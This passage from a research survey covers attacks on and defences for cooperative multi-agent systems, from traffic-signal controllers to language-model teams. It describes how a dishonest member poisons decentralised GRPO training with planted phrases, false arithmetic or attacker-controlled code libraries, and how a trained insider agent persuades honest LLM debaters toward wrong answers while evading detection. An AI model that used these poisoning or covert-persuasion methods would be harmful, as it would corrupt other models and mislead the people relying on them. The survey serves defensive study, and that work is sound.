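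More elaborate filters have a further weakness. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021), an earlier paper on protecting learned communication, cautions that a filter can quickly lose its effect once attackers know about it and adapt. It proposes training the defence against adapting attackers in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

### Finding the compromised signals

If a team could identify its compromised members, it could stop trusting them. Murimi tested this idea with BARD-MARL on simulated grids of 25 and 100 traffic signals. The tests used the four attacks described earlier, with 10%, 20% or 30% of the signals compromised.

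BARD-MARL uses an anomaly detector to rank traffic signals from most to least suspicious, based on two kinds of evidence. The first is each signal's behaviour, such as how varied its phases are and how it moves from one traffic situation to the next. The second comes from the trained policy, which sets how much weight each signal gives to each neighbour.

Murimi scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen compromised signal above a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the average percentage over the three levels of compromise, first for 25 signals and then for 100.

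| Evidence used | Inverted readings | Noisy readings | One fixed phase | Coordinated phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both, as two separate scores averaged together** | 75 / 39 | 53 / 41 | 36 / 74 | 39 / 72 |
| **Both, in a single detector** | 64 / 57 | 49 / 54 | 59 / 91 | 61 / 89 |
| **Behaviour only** | 59 / 50 | 54 / 52 | 58 / 90 | 60 / 88 |
| **Communication only** | 72 / 33 | 54 / 35 | 29 / 34 | 32 / 34 |
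| **Unusual readings only** | 62 / 63 | 51 / 61 | 34 / 71 | 38 / 71 |

The single detector worked well on the larger grid against signals that stayed on one phase or coordinated. It was little better than guessing when the readings were inverted or noisy, and a simple check for unusual readings did better. Communication evidence alone often scored well below 50%, making compromised signals look more trustworthy than honest ones. Ranking signals by their rewards always scored exactly 50%, as it would if all signals shared one reward.

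The best result was 98%, for 100 signals with 10 compromised. But Murimi set the detector to use the true fraction of compromised signals, so it flagged exactly ten. Even then, it caught between seven and eight of the compromised signals on average and flagged two or three honest ones. A city would not know the fraction, and if it assumed 10% when no signals were compromised, the detector would flag ten honest ones.

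Murimi also tried cutting communication with the flagged signals. This did not reliably improve traffic, and made it significantly worse in one test with noisy readings. A compromised signal still controls its junction after its neighbours stop using its messages, and when an honest signal is flagged by mistake, its neighbours lose the information it sent.

### Learning to work with a possible traitor

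Agents may have to act before they know which member is compromised. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trains agents for this situation by modelling it as a Bayesian game, in which players have hidden types and form beliefs about one another. Each agent's type is either cooperative or adversarial and stays fixed for an episode. The attacker controls the adversarial agent's actions, and the other agents update their beliefs from what they observe.

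Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that C is compromised. A compromised C would show a harmful phase 80% of the time, and an honest C would do so 20% of the time. If B sees a harmful phase, Bayes' rule raises its estimate to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

A second harmful phase raises it to 64%, and a third to 88%. B can cooperate with C at first and become more cautious as the evidence builds up.

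Earlier methods looked for the policy that did best on average over all possible traitors, without updating beliefs about who the traitor was. Li and colleagues proved that agents using beliefs eventually do at least as well as these methods against the worst attacker, because their beliefs converge on the truth. That may be too late for a city, since an attacker could leave C alone until rush hour, and B would then have little evidence before the damage began.

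Updating the beliefs exactly requires knowing how every agent behaves, including the attacker, so Li and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the beliefs. Training was centralised and used information about the whole system, but each agent then acted on its own observations. Each episode had only one attacker.

The tests used three simulated games. In the video game StarCraft II, four soldiers, each controlled by a separate agent, fought three enemies. With an earlier method, a compromised soldier that walked away drew two honest ones after it, leaving the fourth to face all three enemies. Soldiers trained with the new method kept concentrating their fire and shielding one another. Across the different attacks, the new method scored 5.8% to 25.5% higher on average than earlier ones, depending on the game. Against the worst attacker, it did about as well as agents that were told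 which teammate was compromised.

The agents also coped with altered observations, which they had not met in training. Li and colleagues reasoned that a false observation does harm only by changing an action, so preparing for bad actions should help with both. Later work by some of the same researchers casts doubt on this. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments and found that robustness to changed actions did not carry over to changed observations. They tested training methods more common than the Bayesian one, but cite it as an example of the same problem. They also found that robustness to small disturbances affecting every agent did not carry over to a larger disturbance affecting one agent.

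They also found that giving all agents the same policy parameters often made teams less robust. Junctions need different strategies, and a shared policy gives every agent the same weaknesses. Decentralised schemes that keep policies private, such as the one by Zhang and colleagues, may avoid this problem.

Other researchers have relaxed the assumptions of the Bayesian game. Sun and Wang describe a 2024 extension by Nika and colleagues that allows several compromised agents, up to a known limit, and agents with different goals. Sun and Wang's own model needs no initial estimate of who is compromised, but it brings back a central planner.

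### Tests on real robots

Almost all these tests, including all the traffic tests, took place in simulators. The 2025 experiments by Li and colleagues came closer to real conditions, using simulators based on real robots, traffic and power-grid data, but the disturbances were still simulated.

The main exception is *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), which reports the first successful attack on real robot swarms. One compromised member steers the others towards a bad collective result through its behaviour alone, without needing to inspect their policies or alter their observations. Encrypting or filtering messages would not stop this attack, because the honest robots are responding to what the compromised robot does.

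*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends that designers of multi-robot systems assume by default that some members are compromised. It calls for research on confirming claims with independent sensors and on how far a compromise spreads. It also proposes simple safety checks on every movement and slower, more thorough ones when something looks wrong, so that checking keeps up with the robots.

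Independent checks take time and energy. In *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (2026), robots controlled by language models build a shared map by gossip and can re-measure places their neighbours have reported. The guaranteed minimum chance of checking a compromised robot's reports depends on the number of links between robots and on how many measurements the team can repeat.

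## Language models that train or decide together

Text is harder to check than a robot's measurements. A solution to a maths problem can end in the right answer and still contain a false step or a call to an attacker's software, and a debater can argue well for a wrong conclusion. Language models exchange text in two settings that need different defences. In the first, computers owned by strangers train a model together, and a dishonest member can alter everyone's parameters in ways that have a lasting effect on the model's behaviour. In the second, trained models debate or vote, and a dishonest member can change the team's decisions but not its parameters.

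### Training on one another's answers

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for language models. The model writes several answers, called completions, to the same question. A simple program scores each one, typically giving 1 if the format and final answer are right and 0 otherwise. The method then compares each completion with the rest of its group:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

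Suppose the model writes four completions and only one is right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right completion has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training then makes every token (a word or part of a word) in the right completion more likely, and every token in the wrong ones less likely. Comparing the completions replaces the critic, so there are no critic parameters to share.

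Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, explain why this suits decentralised training. Members write completions separately and exchange them as text. Each member then scores all the completions and updates its own model. In their experiments, a round had 32 questions with 12 completions each, and a question and its completion together could have at most 1,024 tokens. At four bytes per token, that is at most 1.6 megabytes a round, while the parameters of the model they trained would take about 3 gigabytes. Members can also train different models, because any model can learn from the same text.

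Exchanging text also rules out some attacks on parameter averaging. Members send no parameters, so a neighbour cannot recover a training step by subtraction or overwrite a model in one round. The members usually draw on a common set of questions, which leaves little private data to steal, so the main danger is corruption.

### Teaching bad habits through correct answers

GRPO gives a whole completion one score. If a completion reaches the right answer but its reasoning contains an irrelevant phrase, the phrase gets the same credit as the calculation, so honest models that train on the completion learn to produce both.

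Blagoev and colleagues tested this with four copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model. One of the four was dishonest. They repeated each experiment five times and measured how often the honest models' completions showed the planted behaviour. Within 20 rounds, an attacker could corrupt more than 60% of these completions. The table shows how successful each attack was, including against two defences described below.

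| Planted behaviour | Effect with no defence | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An irrelevant phrase in the reasoning** | In almost 100% of completions by round 40 | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| **A false sum (2 + 2 = 5)** | In about 90% of relevant completions | Did not stop it | Stopped it only after about round 50 |
| **Use of a code library the attacker controls** | In just over 50% of programs | Stopped it | Stopped it |
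| **Needlessly long answers** | More than doubled the length | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The false sum also made the honest models worse at questions that involve adding or multiplying 2 and 2. The code attack succeeded less often, but it may be the most serious because an attacker could add harmful functions to the library after the models are in use.

A small share of dishonest completions can have a large effect. Suppose a fraction *p* of a group's completions are poisoned but earn the full reward, and the rest earn nothing. Each poisoned completion then has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*). Multiplying by *p* gives the attacker's total influence on the group:

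√(*p*(1 − *p*))

This is 0.5 when half the completions are poisoned and 0.4 when only a fifth are. Each success counts for more when successes are rarer, which partly makes up for their smaller number. The attacker's influence falls as honest models improve, because its completions no longer score far above the group's average. If every completion in a group earns the full reward, all the advantages are zero and the models learn nothing from that group.

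The success of an attack also depends on how members divide the work. Four members could each write all 12 completions for eight of the questions, or three completions for every question. In the first arrangement, reducing the share of dishonest members barely weakened the false-sum attack, because the attacker still controlled whole groups of completions. In the second, attacks failed when the dishonest share was very low. Mixing members' completions within each group is therefore an easy precaution, but it isn't enough on its own. The phrase and code attacks in the table used the second arrangement.

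Blagoev and colleagues tested two of the attacks with the correct answers withheld from members, and both still worked. The attacker could usually work out the answers using the model. The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, although most took longer. Both sizes are far smaller than those of today's leading models.

### Checking tokens and asking a judge

If all members hold the same model, each can check whether that model would plausibly have written a completion. The token check rejects a completion if any token is outside the model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. This takes little compute because the model reads the completion only once. The check caught the irrelevant phrase and the unfamiliar library. It missed the false sum, probably because "5" is already a possible continuation for a small model, and it missed the long answers because the shared model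 had written them.

Blagoev and colleagues suggest, but did not build, a stricter version in which members publish the random seed behind each completion and use software that gives identical results on every machine. Anyone could then regenerate a completion and check that it matches exactly. Neither version works when members train different models, unless each member keeps a copy of every other member's model.

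The second defence uses a separate language model as a judge, which cancels the reward for any completion it finds false or irrelevant. When a judge with 14 billion parameters wrote out its reasoning first, it accepted only 1.5% of completions with false sums and 3.8% of those with the planted phrase, but it also rejected about a quarter of the correct solutions from the dataset. Without written reasoning, it accepted 95% of the correct solutions but also 86% of completions with the planted phrase. A judge with 32 billion parameters accepted 96% of the correct solutions but also 37% of completions with the phrase.

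The false sum spread for about 50 rounds even though the judge caught nearly all the completions that contained it. The few that got through probably had a disproportionate effect. If one completion in a group of 12 earns a reward and the others earn nothing, its advantage is 3.3. The honest models later unlearned the error.

Two simpler defences failed. Penalising a model for drifting from its original behaviour gave little protection and slowed honest learning. Using the model in training as its own judge failed because training rewarded only its answers to the questions, so it learned to approve everything. Blagoev and colleagues also reject filtering out completions with unusual rewards. Early in training, the other models need to learn from rare successes, so the filter would repeat the mistake of discarding the one controller with an unusual queue.

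A length limit would contain the last attack, though the right limit depends on the task. None of the attackers adapted to the defences, for example by writing text designed to fool the judge, so the success rates are probably optimistic.

### How open networks check strangers' work

Several networks have already trained language models on computers owned by strangers. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were large *pre-training* runs, in which a model learns to predict text before any reinforcement learning. Grail is a platform for reinforcement learning.

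| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B | grail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What members contribute to the shared model** | Compressed model updates | Parameters for one part of the model | Completions |
| **Main check** | Whether an update improves predictions | Whether the member runs approved software | Whether the right version of the model processed the text |
| **Who combines contributions** | Every member, using updates that a validator selects | Computers run by the organiser | A central trainer |

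In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight powerful graphics processors could take part. Members uploaded their updates to online storage, and a validator tested a sample of them by measuring the model's prediction error before and after applying each one. It also compared the improvement on data assigned to that member with the improvement on other data. For example, if an update cuts the error from 2.50 to 2.46 on the member's assigned data but from 2.50 to 2.44 on random data, the member probably copied someone else's work, so it gets a negative score.

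The network also scales each update relative to the median size, so that one huge update cannot dominate. Scaling limits an update's size but not its direction. An update that improves predictions in general while adding a behaviour that rarely appears might pass both checks. The finished model performed about as well as centrally trained models of similar size, but ordinary benchmarks would probably not reveal such a behaviour.

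*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 contributors' machines trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, over 40 days. Contributors could join and leave at any time. The system splits the model into seven stages. Each contributor's machine holds one of the middle stages, and Pluralis, the organiser, runs the first and last. A gatekeeper verifies the software of every machine that tries to join.

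Only Pluralis's machines average the parameters. Avraham and colleagues say this is for reliability, because a contributor that left in the middle of a round would spoil part of the average. The averaging procedure excludes machines that respond too slowly but does not filter parameters by their values, so protection against false parameters must come mainly from the software check. Avraham and colleagues also say that no single party ever holds the complete model, but Pluralis runs the service that saves copies of it during training, so the claim presumably applies only to contributors.

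Grail comes closest to exchanging completions as described above. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes how anonymous members write completions and a central trainer learns from them. Validators check a fingerprint of the model's internal activity at each token, with some tolerance for differences between machines. This prevents members from using an outdated or altered model. However, the fingerprint identifies only the model that processed the text, which may not have chosen the words. A check on how likely the words were would still help, but neither check would catch a long answer that the model really wrote.

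All three networks rely on a central party to select, admit or combine contributions, which makes them more like federated learning than like the five traffic controllers. Blagoev and colleagues also mention SAPO, a decentralised variant of GRPO already in practical use. Its members may train different models and score completions themselves. This design is closer to the one in their experiments, and the token check would not work on it.

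### An insider in the discussion

When trained models debate, a dishonest member has to persuade the others. Two studies from one research group at Tulane University tested how well a dishonest member can learn to do this.

In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three honest agents and one insider played an agreement game. Each agent started at a random whole number from 0 to 20, and the honest agents had ten rounds to reach the same number. In each round, every agent sent a short message and chose its next position. The honest agents ran on GPT-4o, with instructions to be stubborn, suggestible or neutral.

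The researchers trained the insider with reinforcement learning. To avoid playing thousands of games with real language models, they first used 1,000 recorded games to train a small network that predicts how each type of agent will move. The insider practised against this network and learned which positions to choose. Its messages came from a template.

The honest agents agreed in 95% of games without an insider, 83% with the trained insider, and 86% with an untrained insider that was only instructed to prevent agreement. With 500 games in each condition, the difference between 83% and 86% could easily be due to chance. But in teams with two stubborn agents and one neutral one, agreement rose from 82% to 96% when the trained insider took part. The authors call these results preliminary and did not test a defence.

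The later study gives much stronger evidence. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the small network with a language model that imitates the honest agents' messages as well as their decisions, so the insider could practise its wording. With three honest agents running on Qwen3.5-9B, the insider reduced agreement in the same game from 46% to 14%.

An insider could do much of this damage without persuasion. One that picked positions at random reduced agreement to 30%, and one that always moved to whichever end of the line was farthest from the others reduced it to 24%. The two studies also used different models, which agreed at very different rates without an attack, so the larger fall alone does not show that the training improved.

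Persuasion mattered more in the second test, a debate. Three honest agents and an insider discussed multiple-choice questions for three rounds, and only the honest agents' final answers counted. The attack reduced their accuracy from 69% to 25%, compared with 43% under the best earlier attack. In the debates, the insider also wrote several possible messages, used its copy of the honest agents to predict the effect of each, and sent the most promising one. With neither the training nor this selection step, accuracy was 61%, so most of the effect was learned.

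A language model that read the transcripts identified the insider in only 13% of debates, and it wrongly accused someone in 20.5% of debates that had no insider. The insider had learned to present plausible derivations, sound certain and claim that the group already agreed with it, all of which honest debaters also do.

In the agreement game, the attack did not work on agents running Gemma-3-12B, one of the six other models tested. It was also ineffective when the insider was linked to only one agent, and most effective when the insider could reach every agent. Adding links helps agents share information, but it also lets a persuasive member reach more of them.

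### Predicting what teammates will say

Both insiders used inference before attacking. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise whether an agent was stubborn, suggestible or neutral from its positions and messages. After watching one game, it classified every agent correctly. An insider that used these classifications did almost as well as one that knew the types, with agreement at 84% for the first and 83% for the second. Real agents would not fall so neatly into three types, so the perfect score shows only that strong differences in instructions are easy to detect.

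The copy made by Ju and colleagues was a more general form of inference. In debates, it predicted an honest agent's next answer 75% of the time. That is close to the maximum, because the agent's own answers matched only 78% of the time when the researchers ran it twice on the same conversation. The copy was also better than simpler models at predicting when an agent would change its answer, which is what a persuader most needs to know.

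The insider knew the honest agents' instructions but was nearly as effective after the researchers reworded them, so keeping the exact wording secret would give little protection. Transcripts may be more sensitive. Training the copy took about 3,000 recorded debates, and an outsider who obtained them could train one too, although only a member could use it to steer the discussion. Inkawhich and colleagues demonstrated the same sequence of listening, copying and attacking on game-playing agents.

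### Judging the content instead of the sender

Some defences ask agents how confident they are and give more weight to confident answers. One such method is called CP-WBFT. A dishonest agent can simply claim to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, propose that each agent should score the answers it receives and ignore what senders say about themselves. Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), repeats four steps:

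1. Each agent sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores every answer it receives from 0 to 1, as well as its own.
3. It discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own.
4. It revises its answer using the ones that remain.

Suppose *F* is 2, and an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. It discards the answers that scored 0.4 and 0.2 and considers the others.

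Lee and colleagues tested groups of seven agents, usually four strong, two weak and one dishonest. The dishonest agent claimed complete confidence in poor answers. On one set of maths problems, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 79% to 48% with CP-WBFT but rose from 77% to 80% with SAC. In a harder test, four honest agents using GPT-5.6 faced three dishonest ones. The honest agents could solve every problem alone, but discussion lowered their accuracy to 10% with CP-WBFT and 93% with SAC.

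SAC also requires many calls to a language model. Seven agents that exchange answers for six rounds make 91 calls for each question, compared with seven if each answers once. The method depends on the agents' judgement, so an agent that is confident in a wrong answer may discard its neighbours' correct ones.

The dishonest agents in these tests only repeated answers from a weaker model. Ju and colleagues tried the same method and two others against their trained insider. The table also includes their own defence.

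| Defence | Agreement, no attack | Agreement, under attack | Debate accuracy, no attack | Debate accuracy, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 46% | 14% | 69% | 25% |
| **Discarding extreme values** | 46% | 23% | 68% | 46% |
| **Reported confidence (CP-WBFT)** | 72% | 14% | 68% | 32% |
| **Scoring content (SAC)** | 25% | 14% | 68% | 37% |
| **Adversarial training** | Not tested | Not tested | 71% | 69% |

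SAC recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost in the debates, and in the agreement game it made honest agents agree less often even without an attack. Scoring content helps against bad answers, but much less when they come with a persuasive argument, because the agent scoring the argument is also the one it is meant to persuade.

Adversarial training changes the agents instead of filtering their messages. Ju and colleagues collected conversations in which the insider tried to sway the honest agents, and trained those agents to prefer replies that matched their own answers when not under attack. This also protected them against the strongest earlier attack, which had not been part of the training. Their accuracy under that attack was 68%, compared with 43% for agents without this training.

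Accuracy without an attack rose slightly, so these tests show no sign that training agents to keep their original answers made them too resistant to correction by honest agents. The more important limitation is that the researchers did not retrain the insider against the improved agents, which a determined attacker would do.

### Which older results carry over

The classical limit of fewer than one-third dishonest members, or at most two in a team of seven, still applies when agents can rely only on what they tell one another. Many debates are not bound by this limit, because an agent can work out the answer for itself. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that teams of seven language-model agents performed satisfactorily with as many as six malicious members, whereas conventional agents failed with more than two or three.

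An honest agent that can solve a problem doesn't need a majority, so this does not contradict the theorem. But the paper also reports satisfactory accuracy before the team applied its defence. If that figure is an average over all seven agents, the malicious ones must often have given correct answers. The experiment would then provide little evidence about attackers like the trained insider.

Lee and colleagues need a weaker graph condition than numerical filters do, because only low scores count against an answer. Their graph must be (*F* + 1)-robust rather than (2*F* + 1)-robust, so it can have fewer links. They prove that an agent scores every answer it keeps at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent, and that filtering never splits the network into isolated groups. Neither guarantee prevents a false but persuasive answer from getting the highest score.

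Filters based on distance require numerical positions. In a multiple-choice debate, there is no natural extreme to discard, because option B is no closer to C than to F. In the agreement game, discarding extreme positions raised agreement from 30% to 66% against an insider that moved at random. Against the trained insider, the filter could remove its position but not the effect of its words, and agreement reached only 23%.

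Classical results also assume that only a limited number of members are dishonest and that the rest follow the protocol. But an attacker can persuade honest members to adopt its answer, and copies of one model may all accept the same argument. Suppose each agent has a 30% chance of being fooled by an argument. If nine agents fail independently, a majority is fooled about 10% of the time. If they always fail together, a majority is fooled 30% of the time, and adding more copies doesn't lower that rate.

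The debates offer some evidence that the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Without an attack, each honest agent was right 69% of the time. If three such agents had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 77% of the time, but it was right only 69% of the time. Shared training could explain this, but so could discussion, which makes agents agree, or questions that are hard for everyone. Ju and colleagues left the study of teams that combine different models to future work.

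Li and colleagues found that teams were often less robust when their members shared policy parameters, and using different language models might similarly reduce shared failures. In decentralised training, however, the token check works only if everyone has the same model, so a network that varied its models to resist persuasion would lose its least compute-intensive way of checking completions.

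## Whether privacy and resistance to dishonest agents can be had together

Defences against dishonest agents usually work by examining messages, which defences against curious agents hide. In the earlier example, controller C held 4, received 7 and 100, and could limit the harm by taking the median. With secure aggregation, C would learn only the total of the three numbers, 111, so it would have to accept the mean and could not tell which neighbour lied.

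Researchers have partly combined privacy with resistance to dishonest agents, but so far the methods that do this best need either a central server or far more communication than most teams could handle.

### Why each defence weakens the other

Differential privacy leaves individual messages visible but adds noise to them, which makes false ones harder to detect. Suppose four honest agents hold 6, 7, 7 and 8, and a dishonest fifth sends 12. A trimmed mean discards the 6 and the 12 and returns 7.33, close to the honest mean of 7. If the honest agents add noise first, they might send 1, 11, 6 and 13. The 12 is no longer an outlier, so the trimmed mean discards the 1 and the 13 and returns 9.67. The noise alone moved the honest mean only to 7.75, so much of the error comes from the false value.

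Adding the noise after filtering would avoid this, but somebody would have to see the unprotected messages. The noise would also have to be larger, because a filter's output can depend heavily on one agent's message. If five agents hold 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and one of the zeros becomes a 10, the mean rises from 4 to 6 while the median jumps from 0 to 10. Hiding that change takes five times as much noise for the median as for the mean. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) warns that many robust rules are this sensitive, so simply adding noise to them does not guarantee that training settles near a solution.

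Some filters resist lies by favouring an agent's own state. Under *self-centred clipping*, an agent moves each value it receives to within a set distance of its own before averaging. With a limit of 2, C would treat both the 7 and the 100 as 6, and average them with its own 4 to get 5.3. This limits the harm from the lie, but C also ignores part of what its honest neighbour sent. Its model therefore stays closer to its own data, which helps membership inference. When Pasquini and colleagues ran their echo attack on 36 agents using this rule, it tended to increase the leakage.

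Lee and Panagou's two-hop method detects altered messages by having neighbours relay copies, which exposes parameters to more agents. Their ten-agent design has 24 links and three core agents, and each of the other seven agents has only three neighbours. By the count that Ji and colleagues used, direct messages alone would expose 48 of the 90 ordered pairs of agents, or 53%. But the core agents forward everything they receive, so every agent receives everyone's parameters and the figure rises to 100%.

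With those copies, an agent that knew the averaging weights and learning rate could also calculate the private rewards of agents it has no link to, using the same subtraction that exposes a neighbour's rewards. These risks are an inference from the protocol, not an experimental result.

### Secure aggregation and noise on sparse graphs

Secure aggregation would stop a member from isolating a neighbour's update, and so from calculating the exact message that overrides a model. But it hides an update only by mixing it with others, and agents in a sparse graph have few neighbours whose updates can be mixed. Pasquini and colleagues found that a decentralised team could match the privacy of federated learning against curious members only by using secure aggregation on a complete graph. With 100 agents, that means 9,900 messages per round, compared with 200 through a server, plus the cryptographic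 overhead.

Filtering also works better on dense graphs. According to *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025), existing robust methods for peer-to-peer learning generally need complete or dense networks, so doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the traffic.

Two colluding members can get around secure aggregation by subtracting one total from another, even on a complete graph. Practical protocols let a round finish when a member drops out, and Pasquini and colleagues point out that a colluder can fake a dropout. Suppose the five controllers, A to E, are all linked and hold 10, 4, 7, 1 and 13. B collects the total of 35. D pretends that C has failed and collects 28. The difference is C's value, 7. Requiring proof that each total is correct would not prevent this, because both totals are correct.

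Federated learning has a similar weakness if the server is dishonest. Gilbert (2022) explains in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* that secure aggregation usually assumes the server tells clients the truth about who is taking part. A malicious server could invent 99 clients, add their known updates to one real update, and then subtract them from the total to recover the real one. Public-key encryption prevents anyone but the intended recipient from reading a message, but it doesn't verify that the recipient is genuine.

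Noise also reduces accuracy more on a sparse graph. With secure aggregation, each agent can add only part of the noise that the total needs. Suppose the total needs noise with a standard deviation of 10. With 100 contributors, the error in the average is 10/100, or 0.1. With three, it is about 3.3. Without secure aggregation, each of the 100 agents would have to add the full noise itself, as in local differential privacy, and the error would be ten times larger. Pasquini and colleagues concluded that, with the techniques then available, decentralised learning could not match the balance between privacy and accuracy that a trusted server allows.

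### The minimum cost of having both

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved how much accuracy a team must give up. They considered *n* agents with *m* records each, of which up to *f*, fewer than half, may be dishonest. The agents communicate only with a server, which follows the protocol but is curious, so each agent must protect its own records. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the error of any such method is at least

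d/(ε²nm²) + f/(ε²nm²) + fG²/n

where d is the number of parameters, ε is the privacy setting and G measures how much the honest agents' data differ. The part containing d is the price of privacy alone. The part containing G is the price of dishonest agents alone, and it grows with differences between honest agents because the team can't tell which of them to exclude. The middle part arises only when a team wants both protections.

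Combining privacy with resistance to dishonest agents adds a minimum error of f/d times the error from privacy alone, where f is the number of dishonest agents and d is the number of parameters. This is 1% for 10 dishonest agents and 1,000 parameters, but 50% for one dishonest controller and a critic of two parameters. The conflict therefore need not be severe for large models, but common filters may add much more error than this minimum. For the median, the available guarantee allows an added error d times larger than the minimum, which with 10 dishonest agents is ten times the error from privacy alone.

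To reach the minimum, Allouah and colleagues designed a rule that checks every group of *n* − *f* messages and averages the group with the least variance along its most variable direction. With 100 agents, 10 of them dishonest, the rule has to check about 17 trillion groups.

The proof concerns estimating an average. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates the conflict with the same task, because many training methods reduce to it under standard assumptions. The proof also requires very strict privacy, with ε below about 0.007 for 100 agents with 1,000 records each. Allouah and colleagues say a different proof could remove this condition but would give a looser bound.

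The bound should also apply without a server if every agent adds enough noise to protect itself from anyone who reads its messages, because a server could run the same protocol by passing the messages along. One way to avoid the bound is to trust the server to add the noise. Privacy and robustness can then even help each other, according to research that Allouah and colleagues cite. The other way is to let agents share secrets that the curious party doesn't know.

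### Noise that cancels out

*The Privacy Power of Correlated Noise in Decentralized Learning* (Allouah, Koloskova and colleagues, 2024) describes Decor, a method that uses shared secrets. Each pair of neighbours exchanges a random seed once, over an encrypted link. In each round, both neighbours use the seed to generate the same new random number, then one adds it to its message and the other subtracts it from its own.

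Suppose three linked agents hold 3, 6 and 12. The random number is 20 for the first and second agents, −35 for the first and third, and 10 for the second and third.

| Agent | Its number | Shared noise | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 3 | +20 − 35 | −12 |
| **Second** | 6 | −20 + 10 | −4 |
| **Third** | 12 | +35 − 10 | 37 |

The messages reveal little about the numbers, but they still average exactly 7. Each agent also adds a little independent noise to protect the average itself.

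On a sparse graph, one round of averaging does not remove all of the shared noise. Allouah and colleagues proved that the effect of the remaining noise fades faster than the other errors as training continues. For a given level of privacy, the final error is proportional to d/(n²ε²), the best possible with a trusted server, whereas independent noise gives d/(nε²). The proof covers smooth problems that satisfy a condition similar to convexity, and assumes that every agent follows the protocol.

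Any connected graph is enough for privacy against an eavesdropper who hears every message but knows no seeds. If members are curious but don't collude, the graph must stay connected after the loss of any one agent. The five-controller line doesn't meet this condition. B is A's only neighbour, so it knows all of A's shared noise and can subtract it. A ring stays connected, but A's two neighbours, B and E, could still subtract its noise if they colluded.

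In tests with 16 agents and an outside eavesdropper, Decor on a ring came within one percentage point of a trusted server's accuracy on handwritten digits. At the strictest privacy setting, independent noise lowered accuracy by almost 10 points. This answers much of Pasquini and colleagues' objection about the accuracy lost to noise, at least for agents that can share a secret with each neighbour. *Optimizing Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning with Generalized Correlated Noise* (2025) argues that letting agents share noise with more than their immediate neighbours can further improve the balance between privacy and accuracy.

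However, shared noise makes filtering harder. In the example, a filter that discarded the 37 as extreme would leave −12 and −4, whose average is −8. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) addresses this with CafCor, in which every pair of agents shares a seed and a server does the filtering. The filter finds the direction in which the messages vary most and reduces the weight of those furthest out in that direction. It repeats this until it has removed enough weight, then returns the weighted average from the repetition in which the weighted messages varied least. This takes at most 2*f* repetitions, so it avoids searching trillions of groups.

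CafCor's error is proportional to (f + 1)d/(n²ε²) when the model has more parameters than there are agents and the agents have similar data. With 100 agents, five of them dishonest, this is six times the error with a trusted server, whereas independent noise makes the error 100 times as large as with a trusted server. The result holds even if all the dishonest agents give the server their seeds, as long as the server follows the protocol.

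Allouah and colleagues tested such a team against an attack that keeps false messages within the normal spread of honest ones. When no dishonest agent shared its seeds with the server, accuracy on handwritten digits was 83%, the same as with a trusted server and no attack. When all the dishonest agents shared their seeds, accuracy fell by 8 points. With independent noise, accuracy was barely 30%, even without an attack.

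These accuracies came with a weak formal privacy guarantee. In this test, ε was 27.8, which allows one agent's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about a trillion. The guarantee covered an agent's entire dataset, which is harder to hide than one record, but such a large factor rules out very little. The honest agents also held similar data, which makes filtering easier.

CafCor would need changes to work without a server, because the shared noise cancels only when one party combines everyone's messages. An agent with two or three neighbours would receive a few very noisy messages and have to guess which were false.

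### Filtering values that nobody can see

*Secure multi-party computation* lets agents calculate a result together without revealing their inputs. Each agent splits its number into random-looking pieces and sends them to different agents, so that no small group can reconstruct the number. The agents could in principle run any filter on the pieces, but sorting and comparing hidden numbers takes a great deal of computation and communication.

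*ImprovDML* (2025) notes that few methods combine privacy with resistance to dishonest agents when there is no server. It describes one by Ghavamipour and colleagues that uses secure computation to compare the directions of hidden updates. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) objects that this method requires every agent to communicate with every other and has no formal guarantee of robustness.

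Giskard finds a median by counting, which is much easier than sorting. Suppose the five controllers hold 10, 4, 7, 1 and 13, and the median is known to be between 0 and 16.

1. Everyone compares its own number with a public guess of 8 and submits a hidden 1 if the number is no higher, or a hidden 0 otherwise. The total is 3, a majority, so the median is at most 8.
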